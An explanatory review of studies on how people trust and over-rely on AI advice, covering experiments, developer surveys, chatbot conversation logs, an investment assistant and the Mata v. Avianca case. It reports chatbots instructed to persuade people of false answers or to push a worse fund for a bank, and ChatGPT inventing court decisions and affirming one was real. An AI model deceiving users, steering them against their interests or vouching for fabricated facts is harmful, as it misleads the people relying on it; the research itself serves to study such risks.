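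Reliance also depends on how good people think they are at the task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask an AI for advice. The researchers measured how similar each final plan was to the AI's. People with more confidence in the AI stayed closer to its advice, and people with more confidence in their own planning moved further from it. Stated confidence matched behaviour here, but a researcher who had asked only about the AI would have missed the role of people's confidence in themselves.

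People's attitudes towards AI can also affect how well they judge. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a human. This is good evidence that the attitude affected how people handled the advice, since a general weakness at spotting fake faces would have shown up in both groups.

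Among the experiments that varied the automation's reliability, Patton and Wickens also found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A company that improves its system might therefore see use rise only half as much as trust ratings. If the same holds in reverse, trust ratings will fall faster than reliance when a system gets worse. The bonus version of the maze showed this pattern.

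### Trust ratings and bets from language models

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tests language models with two experiments adapted from well-known studies of algorithm aversion in people. In the first, eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as flying a plane or recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

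In the second, the prompt listed ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a perfect bettor would have bet on it 50% of the time, but the models favoured it in all six tasks. In predicting students' performance, for example, they bet on it 70% of the time. When the human was better, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm in about 68% of cases, and the larger ones in roughly a quarter.

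When Bo and colleagues labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either, so the preference they showed when the labels differed must have come from the word "algorithm" or the mention of a human. The models' ratings resembled people's answers in the original survey, but their bets did not match people's behaviour, since people tend to avoid betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

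The gap between a language model's ratings and its bets is harder to interpret than a similar gap in a person. The rating prompt contained no information about performance, whereas the betting prompt contained twenty predictions, so the tests differed in more than whether the model gave an opinion or made a choice. A language model also has no money to lose. Bo and colleagues caution that their results describe the text models generate and do not imply that models hold preferences.

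The eight models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern did not hold when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average difference in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. They were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor. Their ratings favoured algorithms slightly more than their bets did, the opposite of the earlier gap. Researchers who use language models in place of human participants in trust experiments could therefore get opposite results from two generations of the same product.

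## Following AI advice that is wrong

Musso and Kappes found that people who would rather have had a human adviser still acted on an AI's advice. That does little harm if they notice when the advice is bad, which several groups of researchers have tested by making AI systems give wrong answers on purpose. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with a chatbot that argued for right or wrong answers. Unless participants learned the correct answers during the experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong every time persuaded them about as often as one that had always been right.

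### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to decide whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size on day 5 or day 9. Students in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

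They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. It was instructed to argue for one answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Participants knew that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it had been told what to argue.

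The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched to its answer.

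The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant felt very unsure about, and the adviser answered it correctly for about half of them. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It was a harder test of the adviser's influence because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

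| Share who switched to the adviser's answer on the last question | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure of own answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, confident and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, confident and correct | 38% | – | 48% |

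The adviser's record made a large difference when students got feedback but no detectable difference when they didn't, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Even students who had just seen the adviser get four answers in a row wrong switched to its answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the other answer, but few of these students seem to have done so.

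However, when an adviser had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, 67% of people with feedback accepted it, compared with 38% of people without. Across both kinds of adviser, people in the third experiment gave up their correct answer about as often with feedback (roughly 40%) as without it (44%). Feedback helped people learn which adviser to believe, so they were less likely to follow the bad one but more likely to follow the good one when it first made a mistake. That trade-off would be sensible in a longer series, where a good adviser is usually right.

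Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer, instead of having a conversation with the chatbot. Hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations 42%, so the chatbot was much more persuasive when it gave arguments than when it only named an answer. Across the first three experiments, people who said they had studied a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

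### What participants said about the adviser

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser on several scales from 1 to 7. On the scale closest to stated trust, they rated how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation. When people had received feedback, these ratings mostly matched their behaviour. In the first experiment, the ratings averaged 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right, 3.9 for the one that had been right half the time and 2.5 for the one that had always been wrong. The rates of switching followed the same order.

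The level of the ratings is harder to reconcile with behaviour than their order, since people who rated an adviser 2.5 out of 7 had followed it 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues interpret this as people recognising that the adviser was poor but not acting on it. However, participants gave the rating after their last choice, when they had also seen the answer to the fifth question. The rating also concerned "a real situation", while the choice concerned a puzzle on which they had almost no view of their own. A person could sensibly refuse medical advice from such a chatbot and still follow its answer to a question about sourdough.

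In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people's behaviour did not vary with the adviser's record, but their rating of how often it had been wrong did. The average rating was 3.0 for an adviser that had always been right and 4.0 for one that had always been wrong. It was also 4.0 for one that had been right half of the time, so people had only a rough sense of the adviser's quality. Their stated willingness to follow the adviser in real life was higher if it had always been right than if it had always been wrong (4.5 against 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance.

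Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have been somewhat aware that the adviser was unreliable, but not enough to change their choices. Alternatively, their choices may have influenced their ratings. In the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Someone who has rejected more of an adviser's answers may later conclude that it made more mistakes. If so, there is less of a gap between ratings and choices to explain, because people could resist bad arguments on the questions that shaped their ratings but not when making the last choice.

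The third experiment does not settle which reading is right. Without feedback, people again rated the always-wrong chatbot worse in some ways, as less persuasive and more deceptive. But their estimates of how often it erred, which had differed in the second experiment, no longer did. Asking for ratings just before the last conversation would help to separate the two readings, because the last choice could not have affected those ratings.

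Even people who knew the adviser was unreliable could not tell why. Those who had seen it fail every time thought it about as likely that it had made errors (5.7) as that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The cause matters because users can expect accidental errors to be scattered, but should expect a system working against them to fail where failure does the most harm.

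### The same task with a human adviser

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. Over the five conversations, people advised by the AI ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for those advised by a human. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who had talked to the AI identified it correctly.

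People also rated the AI as more persuasive, more likeable and more reliable, so here their stated opinions matched their behaviour. A good record made people more likely to follow advice only when it came from an AI. On the last question, 90% switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, and 55% to that of one that had been right half of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People noticed that the better human advisers had made fewer mistakes, but were not significantly more willing to follow them, either in what they said or in what they did.

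The human advisers had no special knowledge, had to argue against their own first answer about half the time, and wrote messages a quarter as long as the AI's. They sometimes invented facts even when arguing for the right answer, which may be why people gave them so little credit for being right. An expert might have done much better.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who doubt both themselves and the AI can often decline to answer, but Jones and colleagues' participants had to choose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer. The researchers asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that language models were likely to get wrong, and the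 model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

People without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions in one of the first two experiments and 36% in the other. People who could consult AI declined 3% and 6%, respectively. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. In one experiment, people's average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

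The share of right answers fell by 18 percentage points, so the AI must have led people to miss questions they would have got right by themselves. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer would not have lowered that share, because neither counts as right.

In three of the experiments, the researchers also paid some participants for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. The table gives the results of the last two, in which a reminder of the payment appeared with every question.

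| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people consult the AI less, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. It also made them more willing to reject advice they had seen, since accuracy doubled even when the AI's answer appeared automatically. But they were still far less accurate than people without AI. At the rates in the second row, a paid participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 3 cents. Larger payments might have had a greater effect.

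Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's use of the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. Relying on it did turn out badly, but the decision to do so may still have been sensible. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been picked to defeat the AI, and a person who has found chatbots well informed about films has good reason to ask one. When the researchers tried the questions on three more capable models, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others.

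Participants rated their confidence in their own answers, not in the AI, so the rise in confidence does not show that they trusted the AI more. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted it or merely found it easier to commit to an answer once one was in front of them.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked participants about trust and found that it predicted who would follow the AI's wrong answers. Participants solved seven puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, two-thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer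 to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

People with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without a chatbot. They were also more confident overall than people without one (77% against 65%).

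After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI on three items from Jian and colleagues' checklist. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. If someone with average trust accepted 80% of wrong answers, someone one standard deviation above average would accept about 93%, and someone one standard deviation below would accept about 54%. More trusting people also consulted the chatbot more often. Trust was again linked to following wrong answers in the second experiment, which set a 30-second limit for some participants.

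People who reported more trust in these experiments also over-relied more on the chatbot, and the link was stronger than the modest correlations in the previous section would suggest. But participants answered the questionnaire after the task, and in the first two experiments they never learned which answers were right. Some may have reported trust partly because they had already adopted several of the chatbot's answers.

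Shaw and Nave call the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across their three experiments, they counted 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong as surrender. This figure includes everyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer, regardless of how much thought they put into it. The chatbot's errors were ones that people tend to make unaided, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Participants did not answer before consulting it, so some of those counted as surrendering may already have had the same wrong answer in mind.

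The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong advice lowered the share of right answers by 14 percentage points, although people consulted it on only about 53% of those puzzles. If access had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they did. That is a large effect, but a third of what the 79.8% might suggest.

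In the third experiment, 450 people worked either without payment or with 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer. The paid group also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the unpaid group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ in signal detection theory was about 1.2, against 0.3), while the two groups differed much less in their bias towards accepting advice.

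The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that small payments help somewhat without feedback, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback helps without payment. However, feedback had a different use in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Jones and colleagues' adviser had a consistent record that people could learn, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right or wrong at random. Finding out that the chatbot had failed on one puzzle therefore gave people little information about its next answer, except that it was worth checking.

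### A bank's chatbot and the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether people discount advice from a party that stands to gain by it. The study had 3,700 participants and took place at the University of Bayreuth. Each investor set up a savings plan with play money that converted into a real payment, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged more for each purchase and the other charged more at the end. Once an investor had fixed the amount to invest, one fund was certain to pay more however the index moved, but working out which one took some arithmetic.

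The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote either the better or the worse fund. It could identify the better fund, picking it in 99% of test runs when asked neutrally. Some investors were told that the chatbot was a neutral AI adviser. Others were told that it was their bank's chatbot and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Another group received advice from a person who earned a commission.

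| Share who chose the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund | Adviser promoted the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Human lay adviser, commission disclosed | 48.8% | 80.1% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. A chatbot that pushed the worse one cut that share almost in half, and the disclosure did not measurably weaken its influence. Results with and without the disclosure differed by 0.8 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranges from about 7 points more harm with the disclosure to 9 points less, so a small protective effect remains possible. People who stood to earn a commission also steered investors towards the worse fund, but less effectively than the chatbot. Self-described professional financial advisers, tested in a smaller group, came closer to the chatbot's influence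 but did not match it.

The warning was weak. Investors learned from it that the bank had an interest in their choice, but not which fund the bank preferred or how much it stood to gain. They could have guessed that the bank's chatbot would recommend the fund the bank preferred, but a self-serving recommendation would have looked the same as a good one. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a more specific disclosure, such as "we earn more if you choose this fund", would work.

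Investors also had little to lose, because under the experiment's payment rules picking the worse fund cost them at most about 9 pence on average, while the bank or the adviser gained £2.50 from a successful push. The chatbot offered to do tedious arithmetic, and many people may have judged that checking it was not worth the effort to save 9 pence. Over decades of real saving, the same kind of mistake could cost much more.

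### A robot's advice on whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the imagined stakes were life and death. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In a simulated drone mission, participants then saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image showing whether the place held enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried and, at the end of the trial, decide whether to fire a missile.

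A humanlike robot gave its opinion between those two decisions. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed at random, and participants weren't told during the task who had been right. In the first experiment, 135 participants each completed 12 trials with the robot, which was either in the room or shown as a projection.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time and made a firing decision that contradicted their first identification 61.9% of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed anything. Their first identifications were right in 72.1% of cases, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. These figures imply that people gave up about 53% of their correct identifications and 72% of their wrong ones. They were therefore using some judgment of their own, but they still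 became less accurate by following advice that contained no information. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

Participants afterwards rated the robot's intelligence at about 4 on a five-point scale, and those who gave higher ratings changed their minds more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people deferred to the robot because they thought it competent, and not merely because it spoke with authority. Participants' stated opinions matched their behaviour, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, though both showed misplaced confidence in the robot. However, a rating of intelligence is not quite a rating of trust, and people who had just changed several life-or-death decisions on the robot's advice had a motive to think it intelligent.

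People who switched to the robot's answer became no surer that they were right. Their confidence was 49 out of 100 at the start and 48 at the end. Those who kept their own identification against the robot's advice had started out fairly sure of it, at 66. On the film questions, by contrast, people with AI advice were far more confident than people without it. A chatbot's explanation may reassure people in a way that a robot's bare disagreement does not, but the tasks differ too much to say.

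Participants reported taking the mission seriously, and they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. But they knew nobody would die. In a second experiment with robots on a screen, people again reversed most of the decisions the robot disputed, and slightly more when the robot looked and acted more human.

### From chosen questions to ordinary use

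All of these researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong, and most made it wrong at least half the time. Their figures measure how people respond to the AI's errors, but not how often people meet errors or whether using AI leaves them better or worse off overall.

If people treated the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment the same way however often it was right, access to it would improve their average score once it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles instead of 46%. They would also accept about four errors in every 100 answers they looked up, and without feedback they would have little chance of identifying them.

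People would probably treat a better chatbot differently, though it is hard to say how. Those who rarely see an AI fail may stop checking and so accept a larger share of its errors than people did in these experiments. Jones and colleagues' third experiment suggests this, since participants who received feedback were most easily misled by the adviser with a perfect record. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

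The errors also differ from everyday ones. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 mini were instructed to push a particular answer, so they may have argued for it more persistently than an honestly mistaken assistant would. An ordinary chatbot may hedge, or withdraw a claim when the user objects. Even when instructed to defend a falsehood, Jones and colleagues' chatbots gave up their position in 8% of conversations, although GPT-5 never did. On the other hand, the same experiments measured persuasion by having the adviser contradict people. Outside the laboratory, an assistant may instead go along with a user's own mistake, which a count of changed answers would miss because the user's answer stays the same.

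The comparisons between groups should carry over to ordinary use better than the percentages do. When researchers assign feedback, payment or a disclosure at random, both groups face the same unusual questions, so the choice of questions alone cannot explain a difference between them. The size of the difference may depend on the task, however. For example, feedback that arrives within seconds and is certainly correct is much easier to learn from than the outcome of a job application or a pension plan.

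## Surveys and records of use outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions and nobody arranges for the AI to fail. Surveys suggest that many still use AI they say they distrust, and software developers are the best-documented example. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, announced the results of a survey of more than 49,000 people in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Only 33% said they trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% the year before, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Over the same year, the share who used AI tools rose from 62% to 79%, as Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports.

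Falling trust and rising use do not prove that anyone used a tool they distrusted, because the users and the sceptics could be different people. In 2025, however, 79% of developers used AI, and The Decoder reports that 46% said they did not trust the accuracy of AI tools. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least a quarter of developers both used AI and distrusted it, because the two figures add up to 125%.

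These developers may have been consistent, since someone who distrusts an AI can still let it write code, run the code to see whether it works, and correct what is wrong. Most developers in the survey said they spent more time than expected fixing AI-generated code, so they were evidently finding errors. "Use" is also self-reported and vague, because it covers both the 47% who said they used AI tools every day and the 14% who said they used them about once a month.

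People who are learning to program have less experience to check AI's code against, so careful use is harder for them. Among students, AI use rose from 63% to 73% between 2024 and 2025, while the share with moderate or high trust in its accuracy fell from 49% to 37%. Stack Overflow warns that a change in the answer options accounts for part of the drop in trust.

### How a new question raised trust from 31% to 87%

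Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its question about trust in the output of AI tools and agents. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves.)

| Answer chosen in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
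| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked people to rate how much they trusted AI's accuracy, but in 2026 it asked them to choose the conditions under which they trusted it. It added up the four 2026 answers that begin with "I trust it" and reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier (The Decoder gives the earlier figure as 33%). A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could have picked "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed her mind.

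That answer is also weak evidence of trust, because a developer who can easily check the output has little to lose if it is wrong. If trust requires having something to lose, the best figure in the table may be the 6.6% who would trust AI with important decisions. The same survey therefore supports a figure of 7% or 87%, depending on how trust is defined.

Developers' reported use of AI fits these conditions fairly well. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. They mostly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find faults in code (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems already in service, where a mistake reaches customers. In Lee and See's terms, their reliance is specific, because they use AI much more where they can spot its errors than where an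 error would do the most harm.

### Reports of keeping watch

Agents make checking harder, because an agent may take many steps before a person sees the result. In a Stack Overflow survey in the spring of 2026, 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,100. The earlier figures came from the much larger yearly survey, so part of the increase may reflect differences in who chose to answer.

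MSP Channel's *AI agents in the workplace* reports that 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human oversight, and 60% said they prevented agents from making unapproved changes to systems. However, "oversight" could mean reading every line an agent writes or clicking "approve" out of habit. People may also overstate how much they check, because checking is expected of a responsible professional. A log of approvals would show how often and how quickly they approve, but not how carefully they read.

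Investors report a similar mixture of use and caution. A survey by SoFi, a financial services company, found that 75% of investors used AI for their decisions (Action News Jax, *AI investing survey 2026*, 2026). Most said they trusted it, and many said they verified what it told them. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites other recent surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for financial information or decisions. Some of these surveys could count a person as a user for asking a chatbot a single basic question, such as what a bond is.

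### Students who ask the adviser they trust less

Surveys like these seldom ask people why they use something they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering problems, one written by a person and one by an AI, and talked through their preferences. Some of the explanations were wrong. The researchers first hid who had written each one, then showed true labels in one round and swapped labels in another.

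The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because teaching assistants had taught the material before and knew where students got stuck, while AI invented things, reasoned superficially and was bad at mathematics. But they avoided asking the teaching staff because they feared being judged or looking incompetent, or did not want to bother them. AI was private and always available. One student who called it terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another, who knew that AI made mistakes, admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

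At 2 a.m., a student can choose only between AI and no help, much like the woman in the maze. During the day, a more trusted adviser is available, but the student still doesn't ask them. Most of Merkle's investors, by contrast, chose a human professional when they could pick an adviser. Picking a financial professional in an experiment isn't embarrassing, which may be why trust had more influence on their choice.

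Pal and colleagues conclude that judgements of competence drive trust, that social factors drive reliance, and that the two may operate independently. Interviews with eight volunteers from one field cannot establish that, and the researchers did not record how often the volunteers actually consulted AI or a teaching assistant. The interviews also mostly concern whom students ask, which is a different decision from whether to accept the answer. For example, a student who asks AI first and then checks its answer against a textbook uses it heavily without over-relying on it.

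### How often people question a chatbot's answer

Records of real conversations avoid the problems of self-report, at least for what happens on the screen. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections of chatbot conversations. One contains ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that people had shared publicly. The other contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers collect.

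Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model then sorted the users' messages into three groups. Suppose a chatbot says that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the notice says so is *checking*, one who replies that the notice says Monday is *challenging*, and one who moves on is *accepting*.

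Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and accepted the other 71.3%. Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right, so the 71.3% is not an over-reliance rate. If a chatbot were right nine times in ten, a user who could spot every error would need to dispute only one answer in ten. Users may therefore have questioned more answers than they needed to, or they may have questioned correct answers and accepted incorrect ones.

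The true amount of checking could be higher or lower than the analysis found. It counts someone who looked up the deadline on the agency's website and then carried on chatting as accepting the answer. It counts asking "Are you sure?" as checking, although the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. The analysis also leaves out every answer that ended a conversation, so it misses people who acted on the answer as well as those who gave up. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of messages that the model had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many it had missed.

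Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). One would expect this of sensible users, since faulty code often fails visibly and a faulty paragraph seldom does.

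Users who had questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one than users who had accepted an answer. Most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. The remaining difference ranged from 3 points in the opposite direction to about 8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Some conversations have more questioning throughout, and questioning one answer seems to have little effect on whether a user questions the next.

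Users also had few sources to inspect. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% of developers said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. In the recorded conversations, 31.9% of the answers appeared to appeal to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The records may have omitted some links that users saw on screen, and the software that detected appeals to authority was right only about two-thirds of the time. Even so, these users had far less access to evidence than participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, who could open the evidence with one click and most of whom did so every time.

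Answers with links drew more questions than other answers, and so did answers that expressed uncertainty, though only slightly. These are correlations, and the links need not have caused the questions, because a chatbot may be more likely to offer a link when the topic is already contentious.

None of these users rated their trust in the chatbot, so their conversations show how people behave but not whether those who accepted answers without question trusted it most.

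### Investors who followed the advice and benefited

Mezzi, a wealth-management platform in the United States, introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger linked investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. Gupta, Baldinger's doctoral supervisor at New York University, describes some 70,000 pairs of questions and answers in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026).

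The assistant strongly favoured funds that hold many shares, especially index funds, which follow a whole market at low cost. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. Investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some may have been planning the purchase anyway, so this figure alone does not show how much the advice influenced them.

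Investors began using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger estimated its influence by comparing how investors' purchases changed after they adopted it with how other investors' purchases changed over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences). Adoption raised the share of new purchases that went into index funds by 7.6 percentage points, from about 33% to about 41%.

A change in the assistant's hidden instructions provides a second test. In December 2025 the platform rewrote them to encourage recommendations of specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the decision. The share of answers with such a recommendation rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in force and fell by 8 points afterwards. The investors did not choose this change, so their own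 growing interest in funds is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Baldinger measured the benefit as a reduction in *return loss*, the expected return that investors give up by holding too few different investments for the risk they take. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 percentage points for investors with less diversified portfolios. Gupta treats the average as a yearly figure, which would make it worth about $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. These are gains in expected returns, calculated from what people held, so any one investor could still have lost money.

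These investors relied on AI a good deal and, on average, benefited from it. For someone who owns a handful of shares, advice to buy an index fund is usually right, so following it is seldom over-reliance. But the records do not show that the investors could tell good advice from bad. The platform changed what people bought by editing a few instructions, and could presumably have steered them towards an expensive fund in the same way. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot instructed to promote the worse of two funds was very persuasive.

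The study's headline number also comes only from Mezzi's customers, who had chosen to link their accounts to a platform that analyses them and so may be unusually willing to take advice from software. Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger has worked for the company as an unpaid contractor, with no financial interest in it.

Other records suggest that investors notice the quality of AI answers to some extent. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than 1.7 million questions about shares on one of China's largest AI platforms. When the answers gave more accurate trading signals, users tended to respond more positively and to keep using the system. Investors can judge answers more easily than most chatbot users can, because share prices soon give them some feedback.

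Advice that is good for each investor can still cause trouble if everyone gets the same advice. A single Vanguard fund that holds the whole American stock market accounted for 54% of the Mezzi assistant's recommendations. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compared normal trading with periods when ChatGPT was out of service. Small investors' opinions about the same share differed more during the outages, which suggests that ChatGPT normally makes their views more alike. If many investors shared an error, the market would have more difficulty correcting it, even if none of them had been careless.

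### A lawyer who asked the chatbot to check itself

Incident reports record cases in which reliance on AI went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a federal court in New York sanctioned them in June 2023. Biswas and Lin cite the case as an example of what can happen when people rely on apparent authority.

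Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. If so, he overtrusted it in the simplest sense, because he believed it could not make an error that it makes quite often. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. His question would count as checking in Biswas and Lin's analysis.

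His account does not explain everything. The judge, Kevin Castel, found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the decisions after the court had questioned whether they existed. By then they had a strong reason to look the cases up, and reluctance to admit the mistake may explain their behaviour better than trust in ChatGPT does. Another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, had signed the document without checking the cases. He said he had relied on Schwartz, a colleague of many years, so he had put too much trust in a person rather than in ChatGPT. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

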